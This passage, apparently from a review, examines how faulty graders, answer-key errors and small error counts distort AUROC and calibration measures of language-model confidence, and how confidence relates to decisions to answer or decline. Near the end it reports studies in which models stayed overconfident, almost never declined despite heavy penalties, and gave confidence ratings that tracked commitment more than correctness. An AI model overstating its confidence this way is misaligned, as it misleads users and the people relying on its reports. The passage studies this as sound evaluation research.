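If 10% of the labels are wrong, a true AUROC of 0.85 becomes 0.78. An AUROC of 0.5 stays at 0.5.

This formula assumes equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and the damage is greater when errors are rare. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derive a version without that assumption. It simplifies to

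$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (a-0.5)(u+v-1),$$

where $u$ is the share of answers marked right that really are right, and $v$ is the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. With a true AUROC of 0.85 and 10% of labels flipped at random, the results are:

| Model's accuracy | Answers marked wrong that really are wrong | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.78 |
| 80% | 69% | 0.73 |
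| 90% | 50% | 0.67 |
| 95% | 32% | 0.61 |

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, 950 correctly and 50 incorrectly. A grader that misjudges 10% of each group marks 95 right answers wrong and catches 45 real errors, so most of the answers it marks wrong are right.

When researchers compare several confidence signals on one model's answers, random grading errors pull every AUROC towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so the signals keep their order, apart from sampling noise. Comparisons between models are less reliable. Two models with equally good confidence could score 0.73 and 0.61 only because the second is more accurate.

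### When grading errors depend on the answer

Grading errors can also change how the signals rank if the same factor affects both the errors and confidence. Santilli and colleagues show this for answer length.

One popular grader, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with a reference answer. Its usual score combines the share of the answer's words that match with the share of the reference's words that match. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "Canberra" scores 1. In "The capital of Australia is Canberra", only one of the six words matches, so the answer scores 2/7, or 0.29. Researchers have used cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.5, both of which would mark this correct answer wrong.

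Many confidence signals also depend on length. The probability of a whole answer, for instance, falls with each extra token. A correct answer can therefore get both low confidence and a "wrong" label because it is long, making the signal appear to detect an error.

Suppose a model gives 50 short and 50 long answers, and 35 of each are right. Length then says nothing about correctness, and a signal that simply trusts short answers has an AUROC of 0.5. If the grader marks 20 of the right long answers wrong, the labels become:

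| | Marked right | Marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 35 | 15 |
| Long | 15 | 35 |

The same signal now has an AUROC of 0.70.

Santilli and colleagues found this effect when they compared seven graders on four models' answers to four sets of questions. Answer length alone was competitive with proper confidence signals under graders based on shared words or similar text, but it ranked last when language models were the judges. The language-model judges also agreed best with human labels on 450 answers.

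The effect can be large. For *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), researchers at three universities regraded answers from two small open models, using GPT-4o mini as the judge instead of ROUGE-L. The drop was steepest for Mistral 7B. These are four of the six signals on one set of questions taken from Google searches:

| Confidence signal | AUROC with ROUGE-L labels | AUROC with judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
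| eRank (from the model's activations) | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore (from the model's activations) | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Semantic entropy moved from fourth place to first. For the other model, Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROCs of perplexity and semantic entropy barely changed. A faulty grader therefore doesn't inflate every result, and no single downward correction works for all the older studies that used one.

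Ielanskyi and colleagues tested how much a researcher could improve a confidence signal's ranking through the choice of grader. For each signal, they found the grader and settings that made it look best, then counted how often it finished in the top three. The signal based on the lowest token probability in the answer did so 12.5% of the time with an average of several judges and 50.0% of the time with the most favourable grader. For perplexity, the rate rose from 12.5% to 44.4%. A researcher who happens to pick a favourable grader gets the same advantage, though the study doesn't show that anyone has picked one deliberately.

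Some of the disagreement between graders comes from easily overlooked details. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that widely used software for BLEU, another word-matching score, returns zero whenever the answer or the reference has fewer than four words, and most reference answers in these question sets have one or two.

Ilia and Aziz checked automated graders against human labels for four small models and seven confidence signals. The signal that was best by the human labels had an average rank between 1.0 and 2.3 with graders that agreed well with people, but often fell to between fourth and sixth with poor graders. Even random errors lower an AUROC of 0.85 more than one of 0.60, so they affect the best signals most. But random errors alone would not usually push the best signal down to sixth, which means that many of the graders' mistakes must have depended on the answers. Each comparison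 used only 100 questions, so the human ranking is uncertain as well.

Even a perfect grader depends on the answer key. Ielanskyi and colleagues looked at the 15 questions from TriviaQA, a widely used trivia set, on which their judges disagreed most. Most had obvious faults. One asks what kodkods, margays, oncillas and caracals are types of, and the only accepted answer is "(Wild) at", presumably a damaged "(Wild) cat". Another asks who became prime minister of Canada "in November last year".

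### A correlation that did not survive regrading

Cacioli's study of four small open models shows how a grader can produce a finding about confidence. Each model answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperature settings, for a total of 224,000 answers. An earlier version of the paper reported that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence was about its errors, with a perfect inverse rank correlation of −1.00.

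Cacioli's original grader accepted an answer only if its text matched an accepted answer exactly or almost exactly, so it missed correct answers inside longer sentences. Cacioli compared its labels with 1,200 human judgments and found that it had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. The miss rates differed because some models wrote longer answers. After Cacioli changed the grader to accept any answer that contained an accepted one, agreement with the human labels rose from 0.76 to 0.86, and the grader accepted few wrong answers.

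The table gives the results for trivia questions before and after the change. "Information" is Dayan's measure, the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Information before | Information after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 42.8% | 47.8% | 0.292 | 0.300 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.7% | 56.0% | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| Llama 3 8B, chat version | 54.3% | 58.4% | 0.276 | 0.263 |
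| Gemma 2 9B | 60.0% | 62.7% | 0.143 | 0.151 |

The old grader had understated Mistral's accuracy by 13.3 percentage points. Mistral had seemed to be the least accurate of the four models and to have the most informative confidence, but after regrading its confidence ranked third in informativeness. The rank correlation between accuracy and informativeness weakened from −1.00 to −0.80 on the trivia questions and was 0.00 on a second set. Even the original correlation was not strong evidence, since four models fall into exactly opposite orders by chance one time in 24. A correlation of −0.80 or lower occurs by chance one time in six.

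Mistral's AUROC fell from 0.855 to 0.792 after the correction. Random grading errors would have made the earlier figure too low, so the old grader must have tended to reject correct answers in which Mistral had low confidence, as in the example with short and long answers.

The new labels also contain errors. People who checked a further 630 answers found that 18.4% of those the new grader still rejected were correct, a rate that differed between models by a factor of 2.4. Cacioli therefore warns against relying on small differences in the new ranking. Even the claim that Gemma's confidence is the least informative on both sets of questions doesn't match the corrected figures, because Mistral scored lower on the second set (0.085 against 0.108).

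### Declined answers counted as confident errors

Mistakes can also enter before grading starts. An earlier version of Cacioli's study of 20 models reported that DeepSeek-R1's confidence was inverted, so that it kept its wrong answers and withdrew its right ones, with a correlation of −0.80 between keeping an answer and being right. Using only R1's most confident tenth of answers would supposedly have lowered accuracy from 85% to 11%.

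The cause was a set of 72 free-text questions, 71 of which R1 was recorded as declining to answer. For each of those 71, the test software defaulted to keeping the answer and betting on it, and the grader then marked the missing answer wrong. This created 71 confident errors that R1 never made. R1 did withdraw most of its right answers, so with these errors added, its confidence seemed almost perfectly inverted, higher on wrong answers than on right ones.

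Cacioli removed the free-text questions from the main analysis, which left 452 two-choice questions, of which R1 got only six wrong. R1 withdrew all six wrong answers, but also nearly all its right ones, so its decisions to keep or withdraw show neither inversion nor useful discrimination. Its bets still hint at inversion, since it bet on five of the six wrong answers and on fewer than half of the right ones, but six errors are far too few to establish that.

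Text matching also misgraded some free-text answers. It rejected "(1+√5)/2" where the answer key had "golden ratio", and accepted 2.7141 for 2.7183. At least 73 of the 168 errors it recorded across all the models were correct answers. In separate data, the software entered a confidence of 50 whenever it could not find one in a response. This accounted for 980 of the 1,500 confidence values for GPT-oss-120B.

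### Accurate models make too few errors

The precision of an AUROC depends mostly on the size of the smaller group, which for an accurate model is the wrong answers. R1's six errors are an extreme case. Suppose a model's confidence has a true AUROC of 0.80 and the test has 1,000 questions. With 500 errors, the margin of error is about 0.03 either way. With 20 errors, it is about 0.10, and adding more right answers would hardly reduce it. A model that is right 98% of the time has to answer about 5,000 questions to make 100 errors.

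The same shortage makes it hard to show that a model is confident about everything. To conclude this, Cacioli requires that the lower end of a 95% interval for the share of errors given high confidence be above 90%. If a model gives high confidence to all $n$ of its errors, the lower end is

$$\frac{n}{n+3.84},$$

which passes 0.90 at 35 errors. A single exception raises the number needed, and the closer the observed share is to the 95% limit, the more errors it takes:

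| Share of errors with high confidence | Errors needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 35 |
| 97% | 71 |
| 96% | 97 |
| 95% | 139 |

Ten of the 20 models made fewer than 35 errors on the 452 questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers, but the confidence interval for that share has a lower bound of 80%. At the same error rate, resolving this uncertainty would take about 1,800 questions.

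Grading mistakes also distort measured discrimination more when the model makes few errors. Suppose a model is right on 980 of 1,000 questions and the grader wrongly rejects only 2% of the right answers. About half of the answers marked wrong are then actually right, since the grader adds about 20 false errors to the 20 real ones. If the grader's mistakes are random, a true AUROC of 0.85 is measured as about 0.68. A grader can therefore be good enough to measure the model's accuracy but not its discrimination.

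Harder questions would produce more errors, but the result would apply to the model's confidence on hard questions, which may differ from its confidence on the questions users ask.

### Better labels and larger tests

The cheapest improvement is to use several judges. Ielanskyi and colleagues compute the AUROC separately with each judge's labels and average the results. Their judges differ in both the model used and the instructions it receives. With one judge, the choice of judge could move an AUROC by about 0.08 either way. Averaging over four judges halved that spread, and using more than ten added little further improvement. Grading all their experiments this way cost about $40.

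Averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the judges share. Another approach is to keep only the answers on which the judges agree, as *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) does in a study of 13 models. Across all answers, the models' average confidence was only 0.005 higher when they were right than when they were wrong. The gap was still only 0.008 on the answers where three judges agreed, so disputed labels don't explain why it is so small. But the study's main score rose from 0.073 to 0.320 on those answers. Some of that rise may come from cleaner labels, and some from leaving out answers that are hard to judge.

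A small set of human labels can reveal a shared bias. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines such a set with a much larger one that only a judge has labelled, to correct the estimated failure rate. In the simplest version, suppose human labels show that a judge rejects 10% of right answers and catches 80% of wrong ones. If the judge marks 24% of all answers wrong, the true error rate is (0.24 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or 20%. These two rates aren't enough to correct an AUROC, because the judge's error rates may vary with confidence. Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend checking the judge by ranking the signals twice, once with human labels and once with the judge's.

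Tasks with exactly checkable answers need no judge. Ielanskyi and colleagues used programming problems, which can be tested by running the code, and writing tasks with rules that a program can verify. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) introduces SALT, a benchmark for long outputs. In one of its tasks, the model multiplies two matrices and a program checks every number in the result. If the correct entry is 135, both 13 and −135 count as wrong.

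SALT's programs can generate unlimited new problems and adjust their difficulty, which also helps with the shortage of errors. Across more than 50 models, token-based confidence often failed to separate right from wrong entries, though it did better on whole lines. Reasoning made the models more accurate but made their confidence worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Grader bias can't explain these results, but they may not hold for essays or medical advice, which rarely have a single correct wording.

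Researchers can also release the models' raw answers. Cacioli could regrade the 224,000 answers because the original text still existed. For the 452 two-choice questions, the released data include the answer key but not what the models wrote, so nobody can check whether they contain the kind of default values that distorted the first analysis of R1. Cacioli now recommends excluding such values before scoring, reporting how many there were, and choosing the number of questions based on how many errors the model is likely to make.

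Every AUROC should also come with an interval, but the usual interval accounts only for variation in which questions were sampled, not for grading errors. A faulty grader can therefore produce a narrow interval around the wrong value. Mistral's information score was 0.328 on the old labels, outside the interval of 0.189 to 0.226 from the corrected labels.

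## Calibrated numbers or good rankings: what decisions need

Researchers can agree on how to measure calibration and discrimination but disagree about which matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense put calibration first and consider AUROC less useful for deployment. Yona and colleagues advise anyone trying to reduce factual errors to move away from ECE, because a model can have a good ECE even when its confidence does a poor job of separating right answers from wrong ones.

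The best argument for calibration is that people and programs usually deal with one answer at a time. If a model's confidence runs from 0.90 to 0.99 while its accuracy runs from 40% to 95%, its AUROC may be excellent. But someone who receives a single answer marked 0.92 has nothing to compare it with and will probably trust it. A software agent has the same problem when it must decide whether to act, ask or stop, and any program that receives its overconfident errors will build on them. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) also considers agents when it calls for calibration to become a main target of both evaluation and training.

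Yona and colleagues start from a different task, removing errors without losing right answers. Suppose a calibrated model gives 60% confidence to a large group of answers. Four in ten are wrong, but because all the answers have the same confidence, the model has to give them all or withhold them all. Only a signal that better separates the right answers from the wrong ones can help. Poor calibration is also much easier to repair than poor discrimination.

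### What rescaling can repair

Rescaling replaces each confidence $c$ with a new value $f(c)$, where $f$ is strictly increasing, so a higher confidence always stays higher. For a right answer with confidence $c_r$ and a wrong one with confidence $c_w$,

$$c_r > c_w \iff f(c_r) > f(c_w) \qquad\text{and}\qquad c_r = c_w \iff f(c_r) = f(c_w).$$

AUROC depends only on how many pairs are in the correct order and how many tie, so rescaling can't change it, although it can change calibration a great deal. Correcting model B's 0.95 and 0.60 to 0.933 and 0.40 therefore removes its calibration error but leaves its AUROC unchanged. For the same reason, no correction helps model A.

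This supports Yona and colleagues' order of priorities, but the repair works only if accuracy rises with confidence. If answers marked 0.70 are right more often than answers marked 0.80, no increasing function can calibrate both groups. Isotonic regression, a common method that fits the best non-decreasing curve, gives both groups the same value, and the resulting ties can shift AUROC slightly.

The repair also needs labelled answers. B's corrected value of 0.40 comes from 25 answers, 10 of them right. A group of 25 answers with a true accuracy of 50% would have 10 or fewer right about one time in five. A developer would need many more labelled answers to be sure of the correction, and new ones whenever the model, the prompt or the subject changed.

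### From numbers to decisions

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and declining to answer earns 0. An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ points on average, so answering is better than declining only when $p$ is above 0.5. Both of model B's stated confidences are above 0.5, so it answers everything and scores 80 − 20 = 60. Model A also scores 60, so B gains nothing from its better ranking. Once recalibration lowers the weaker group's confidence to 0.40, B declines those 25 questions and scores 70 − 5 = 65.

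The threshold moves with the stakes. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, give the general rule. If a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points, answering pays when

$$p \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

Applying it to the two models gives these scores:

| Cost of a wrong answer | Threshold | Model A | Model B as stated | Model B recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
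| 1 | 0.50 | 60 | 60 | 65 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 20 | 55 | 55 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0 | −10 | 0 |

Poor calibration hurts B only when the threshold falls between its stated confidence and its accuracy, which happens when the penalty for a wrong answer is between 0.67 and 1.5 points or between 14 and 19. At a penalty of 3, B's overconfidence does no harm and its ranking is worth 35 points more than A's. At a penalty of 16, a gap of less than two percentage points between confidence and accuracy makes B worse than A, which declines everything. The size of the gap therefore doesn't predict the loss, and neither does B's ECE, which is 0.0625 in every row.

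A developer could skip the probabilities and pick whichever cut-off on B's stated confidence scored best on earlier questions. Answering only when that confidence is above 0.9 also scores 65 when a wrong answer loses 1 point. But this is recalibration for a single decision, and the developer has to repeat it when the penalty changes. Other decisions need no cut-off. For example, a reviewer choosing which 25 answers to check needs only a good ranking.

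An unadjusted confidence threshold can withhold answers that are reliable enough to use. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna was slightly underconfident on medical specialty-training exam questions, with an ECE of 0.049 in Spanish and 0.062 in English. A threshold of 0.90 withheld 37 Spanish answers, of which three were wrong, and 45 English answers, of which four were wrong. The withheld answers were therefore 92% and 91% accurate, so as a group they met the 90% standard the threshold was meant to enforce. Another model in the study, Microsoft-Decision-1, was badly overconfident, with an ECE of 0.331, even though its AUROC of 0.811 was close to model B's.

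The same confidence threshold can also produce different error rates in different models. Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, tested 13 "decision models", which choose among listed options and return a probability for each. Among answers with a probability of at least 0.90, the error rate ranged from 1.71% to 12.77% depending on the model. A hospital that replaced one of these models with another and kept its threshold could end up accepting answers with more than seven times the error rate.

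### A test on court cases

Some developers hope to improve predictions by combining several mathematical treatments of uncertainty. Saka (2026), who works at the legal AI company JudicialMind, tested this in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* on 200 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. In half of them, the court had found that a state violated the human rights convention. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 read the facts of each case, gave an overall probability of a violation, and scored each paragraph separately. Formulas then combined the paragraph scores.

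| Prediction | AUROC, Opus 4.8 | AUROC, GPT-5.5 | ECE, Opus 4.8 | ECE, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's overall probability | 0.830 | 0.851 | 0.158 | 0.205 |
| Combined paragraph scores | 0.816 | 0.783 | 0.457 | 0.463 |

AUROC here measures how well the scores separate violations from other cases, rather than right predictions from wrong ones. The formulas didn't improve AUROC, and they more than doubled the calibration error.

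For example, in one case where the Court found a violation, Opus gave the nine paragraphs scores between 0.56 and 0.97, with an average of 0.79. But 89.8% of the cases used to set up the formulas had ended in a violation, so one formula treated any paragraph scoring below 0.898 as evidence against a violation. It multiplied these small pieces of evidence together to get a 0.12 probability of a violation.

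Saka then dropped the worst formula, corrected the calibration, and set separate thresholds for the two possible outcomes. In a test on 1,000 cases, the system decided 14% by itself and was right on 96.8% of those. The untuned version had decided 29% and been right on 85.9%, which is a poor baseline because always predicting a violation would have been right 89.8% of the time. The larger test also used scores based on word frequencies instead of the language models' scores. It still shows that better thresholds can make a system safer without a better ranking, but Saka changed too many things at once to show how much the recalibration contributed.

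### What it costs to remove errors

Yona and colleagues estimate how much discrimination a model needs to avoid errors by declining to answer. They simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong. They drew confidences for the right answers from a Beta distribution weighted towards high values, and for the wrong answers from one weighted towards low values. The two distributions overlap heavily, which gives an AUROC of 0.71. They then recalibrated the confidences almost perfectly, to rule out poor calibration as a cause of any loss of right answers, and raised the threshold for answering until errors fell from 25% to 5%. At that threshold, the model withheld 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85 it would withhold about 28%, and the loss falls below 5% only when the AUROC reaches about 0.95.

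The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. Of 1,000 questions, the model would answer about 360 correctly and 50 wrongly, so about 12% of the answers a user sees would still be wrong. Holding errors to 5% of the answers given would mean withholding far more of the right answers, about 97% with the same two curves. That figure depends on the exact shape of the curves near the top of the scale, which Yona and colleagues chose to resemble published results but did not measure. The simulation also treats all errors as equally bad and a declined question as worthless.

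AUROC alone doesn't determine how many right answers a user has to give up to limit errors. Suppose another model also gets 80 of 100 questions right. It gives high confidence to 50 answers, all of them right, and low confidence to the other 50, of which 30 are right. Its AUROC is 0.8125, the same as model B's. If a user can accept five errors, keeping only the high-confidence answers loses 10 right answers with B and 30 with the other model. If the user can't accept any errors, the loss is still 30 with the other model but rises to all 80 with B. Yona and colleagues therefore recommend against relying on AUROC too. They suggest plotting how many right answers are kept at each error rate, much like a risk-coverage curve.

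### Are the AUROC figures still right?

Yona and colleagues put published AUROCs for realistic factual questions between 0.70 and 0.85. Their examples include an average of 0.79 for semantic entropy, a best result of 0.79 for GPT-4 on medical questions, and 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o mini on biographies. These are older models, so the range needs checking.

Newer results for stated confidence are often lower. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) found AUROCs from 0.51 to 0.77 across eight models and four sets of questions. AUROCs for Cacioli's 33 models ranged from 0.498 to 0.806 on MMLU. In *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark that also covers summaries, code and mathematics, Qwen3-8B's stated confidence had an average AUROC of only about 0.60.

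An upper limit of 0.85 for AUROC is too low. Kadavath and colleagues' largest model reached 0.873 on trivia in 2022, after being trained to predict its own success. GPT-4.1's stated confidence reached 0.921 on questions with a single right answer, though it made only 28 errors. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports 0.919 for GPT-5, but GPT-5 made only six errors on the 108 questions. GPT-5 nano made about 31 errors on the same test and had an AUROC of 0.644.

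Specialised detectors do better still, though the labels used to test them raise some doubts. *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing* (2026) averages 0.882 on question answering with Llama 3.1 8B. Its labels come from a program that scores how similar each answer is to a reference, and such labels can favour some detectors over others. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) reports more than 0.98 for a detector that reads the activations of two older 7-billion-parameter models. Its test set, HaluEval, consists largely of deliberately false answers written by another model. The detector may have learned to recognise how those answers are written, which wouldn't help it find a model's own mistakes.

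The best current signals are therefore probably somewhat better than Yona and colleagues assumed, and a developer who uses one might lose less than the simulated 28% of right answers. But none of these results is good evidence that a model can reach 0.95 on its own factual errors, and a developer who used stated confidence would lose more than the 52% with many models.

### What people take from an answer

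A confidence signal inside a model is no use to people who never see it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 122 people answers with the models' ordinary explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these judgments with the models' own token-based confidence, which the participants couldn't see:

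| Model and questions | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of people's judgments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 0.781 | 0.592 |

People did only slightly better than chance, and on the multiple-choice questions they also trusted the models too much. These models are old, and the researchers chose questions so that low and high confidence were about equally common, which makes errors more frequent than in everyday use.

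In a further experiment with 179 people, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied in length. People's confidence followed the wording closely. It also rose with length, although longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC of their judgments was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and the opening phrase. Steyvers and Peters suggest that these superficial features may especially influence people without expertise in a subject.

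Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with low confidence. There, people's judgments were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The matched wording therefore conveyed some of the model's ranking of its answers as well as its level of confidence.

However, the participants' own answers did not become more accurate. They chose an answer to each multiple-choice question after seeing the model's, and most had no special knowledge of the subject. When they rejected the model's answer, their replacement was right 33% of the time, while the model's was right 39% of the time. Knowing which answers to doubt is much more useful to someone who can look up the fact or ask an expert than to someone who can only guess.

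### Whether models act on their own confidence

A developer could tell a model the penalty for a wrong answer and let it decide whether to answer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested this with penalties from 0.1 to 100 points per wrong answer. They gave ten models, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini and DeepSeek, questions from school mathematics, graduate-level science and Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test. The models could answer or decline, and also stated their confidence.

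The models almost never declined, even when a wrong answer cost 100 times what a right one earned. Their stated confidence hardly changed with the cost either. Telling them explicitly to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. The researchers then ignored the models' decisions and applied the threshold $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ to their stated confidence instead. These are average scores on Humanity's Last Exam for costs of 10 or more, adjusted for the size of the cost:

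| Model | Average stated confidence | Score from its own decisions | Score with the threshold applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.506 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.670 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.888 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3 Next Thinking | 0.935 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

Wang, Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models had useful information about their uncertainty and did not use it. The improvement is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because much of it may come from answering less often. A model that declined every question would score zero, which is higher than every score in the table. The models were also extremely overconfident on these questions, with ECEs between 0.47 and 0.85. The decision needed calibrated confidence, with which the threshold would not be expected to give a negative score.

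Other experiments show that confidence does affect what models do. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, first measured four models' confidence on 1,000 factual questions with four options. They then repeated the questions with an added option to decline and a warning to be careful. The models tended to decline the questions on which their confidence had been low. Pushing Gemma 3 27B's activations towards a high-confidence pattern made it decline less often, and pushing them the other way made it decline more. When the researchers told the models to decline below a stated level of confidence, their behaviour changed with that level.

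The two studies differ in their questions and models, but differences in their instructions may explain much of the disagreement. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues gave the models the threshold, while Wang, Zhou and colleagues gave them only the stakes and left them to work out the threshold. Models may be able to follow a rule such as "decline below 70%" without being able to derive it from the stakes. GPT-5 responded to stakes in Servajean and Servajean's experiments, but it had to choose between two answers and could not decline.

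A model that acts on its confidence may not be acting on its chance of being right. In the study that found AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.77, Kumaran had models answer questions and rate their confidence. Later the models saw their answers again and chose whether to give them to a user or say "I don't know". On average, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, by 0.16 in AUROC, while token probabilities showed no such difference.

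A model's confidence could predict its choices better than it predicts the truth simply because the model withholds answers below some level of confidence. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. In the four models that Kumaran ran without reasoning, what remained of the confidence ratings given in words still predicted the choice (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (median 0.49). Part of a stated confidence therefore seems to reflect how likely the model is to stand by its answer, whether or not the answer is right.

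The models did withhold wrong answers more often than right ones in every test, by 3 to 26 percentage points. A developer who wants a more selective filter can set the threshold outside the model. The developer can use labelled answers to measure how often the model is right at each confidence level, then decide which levels to accept based on how serious an error would be.
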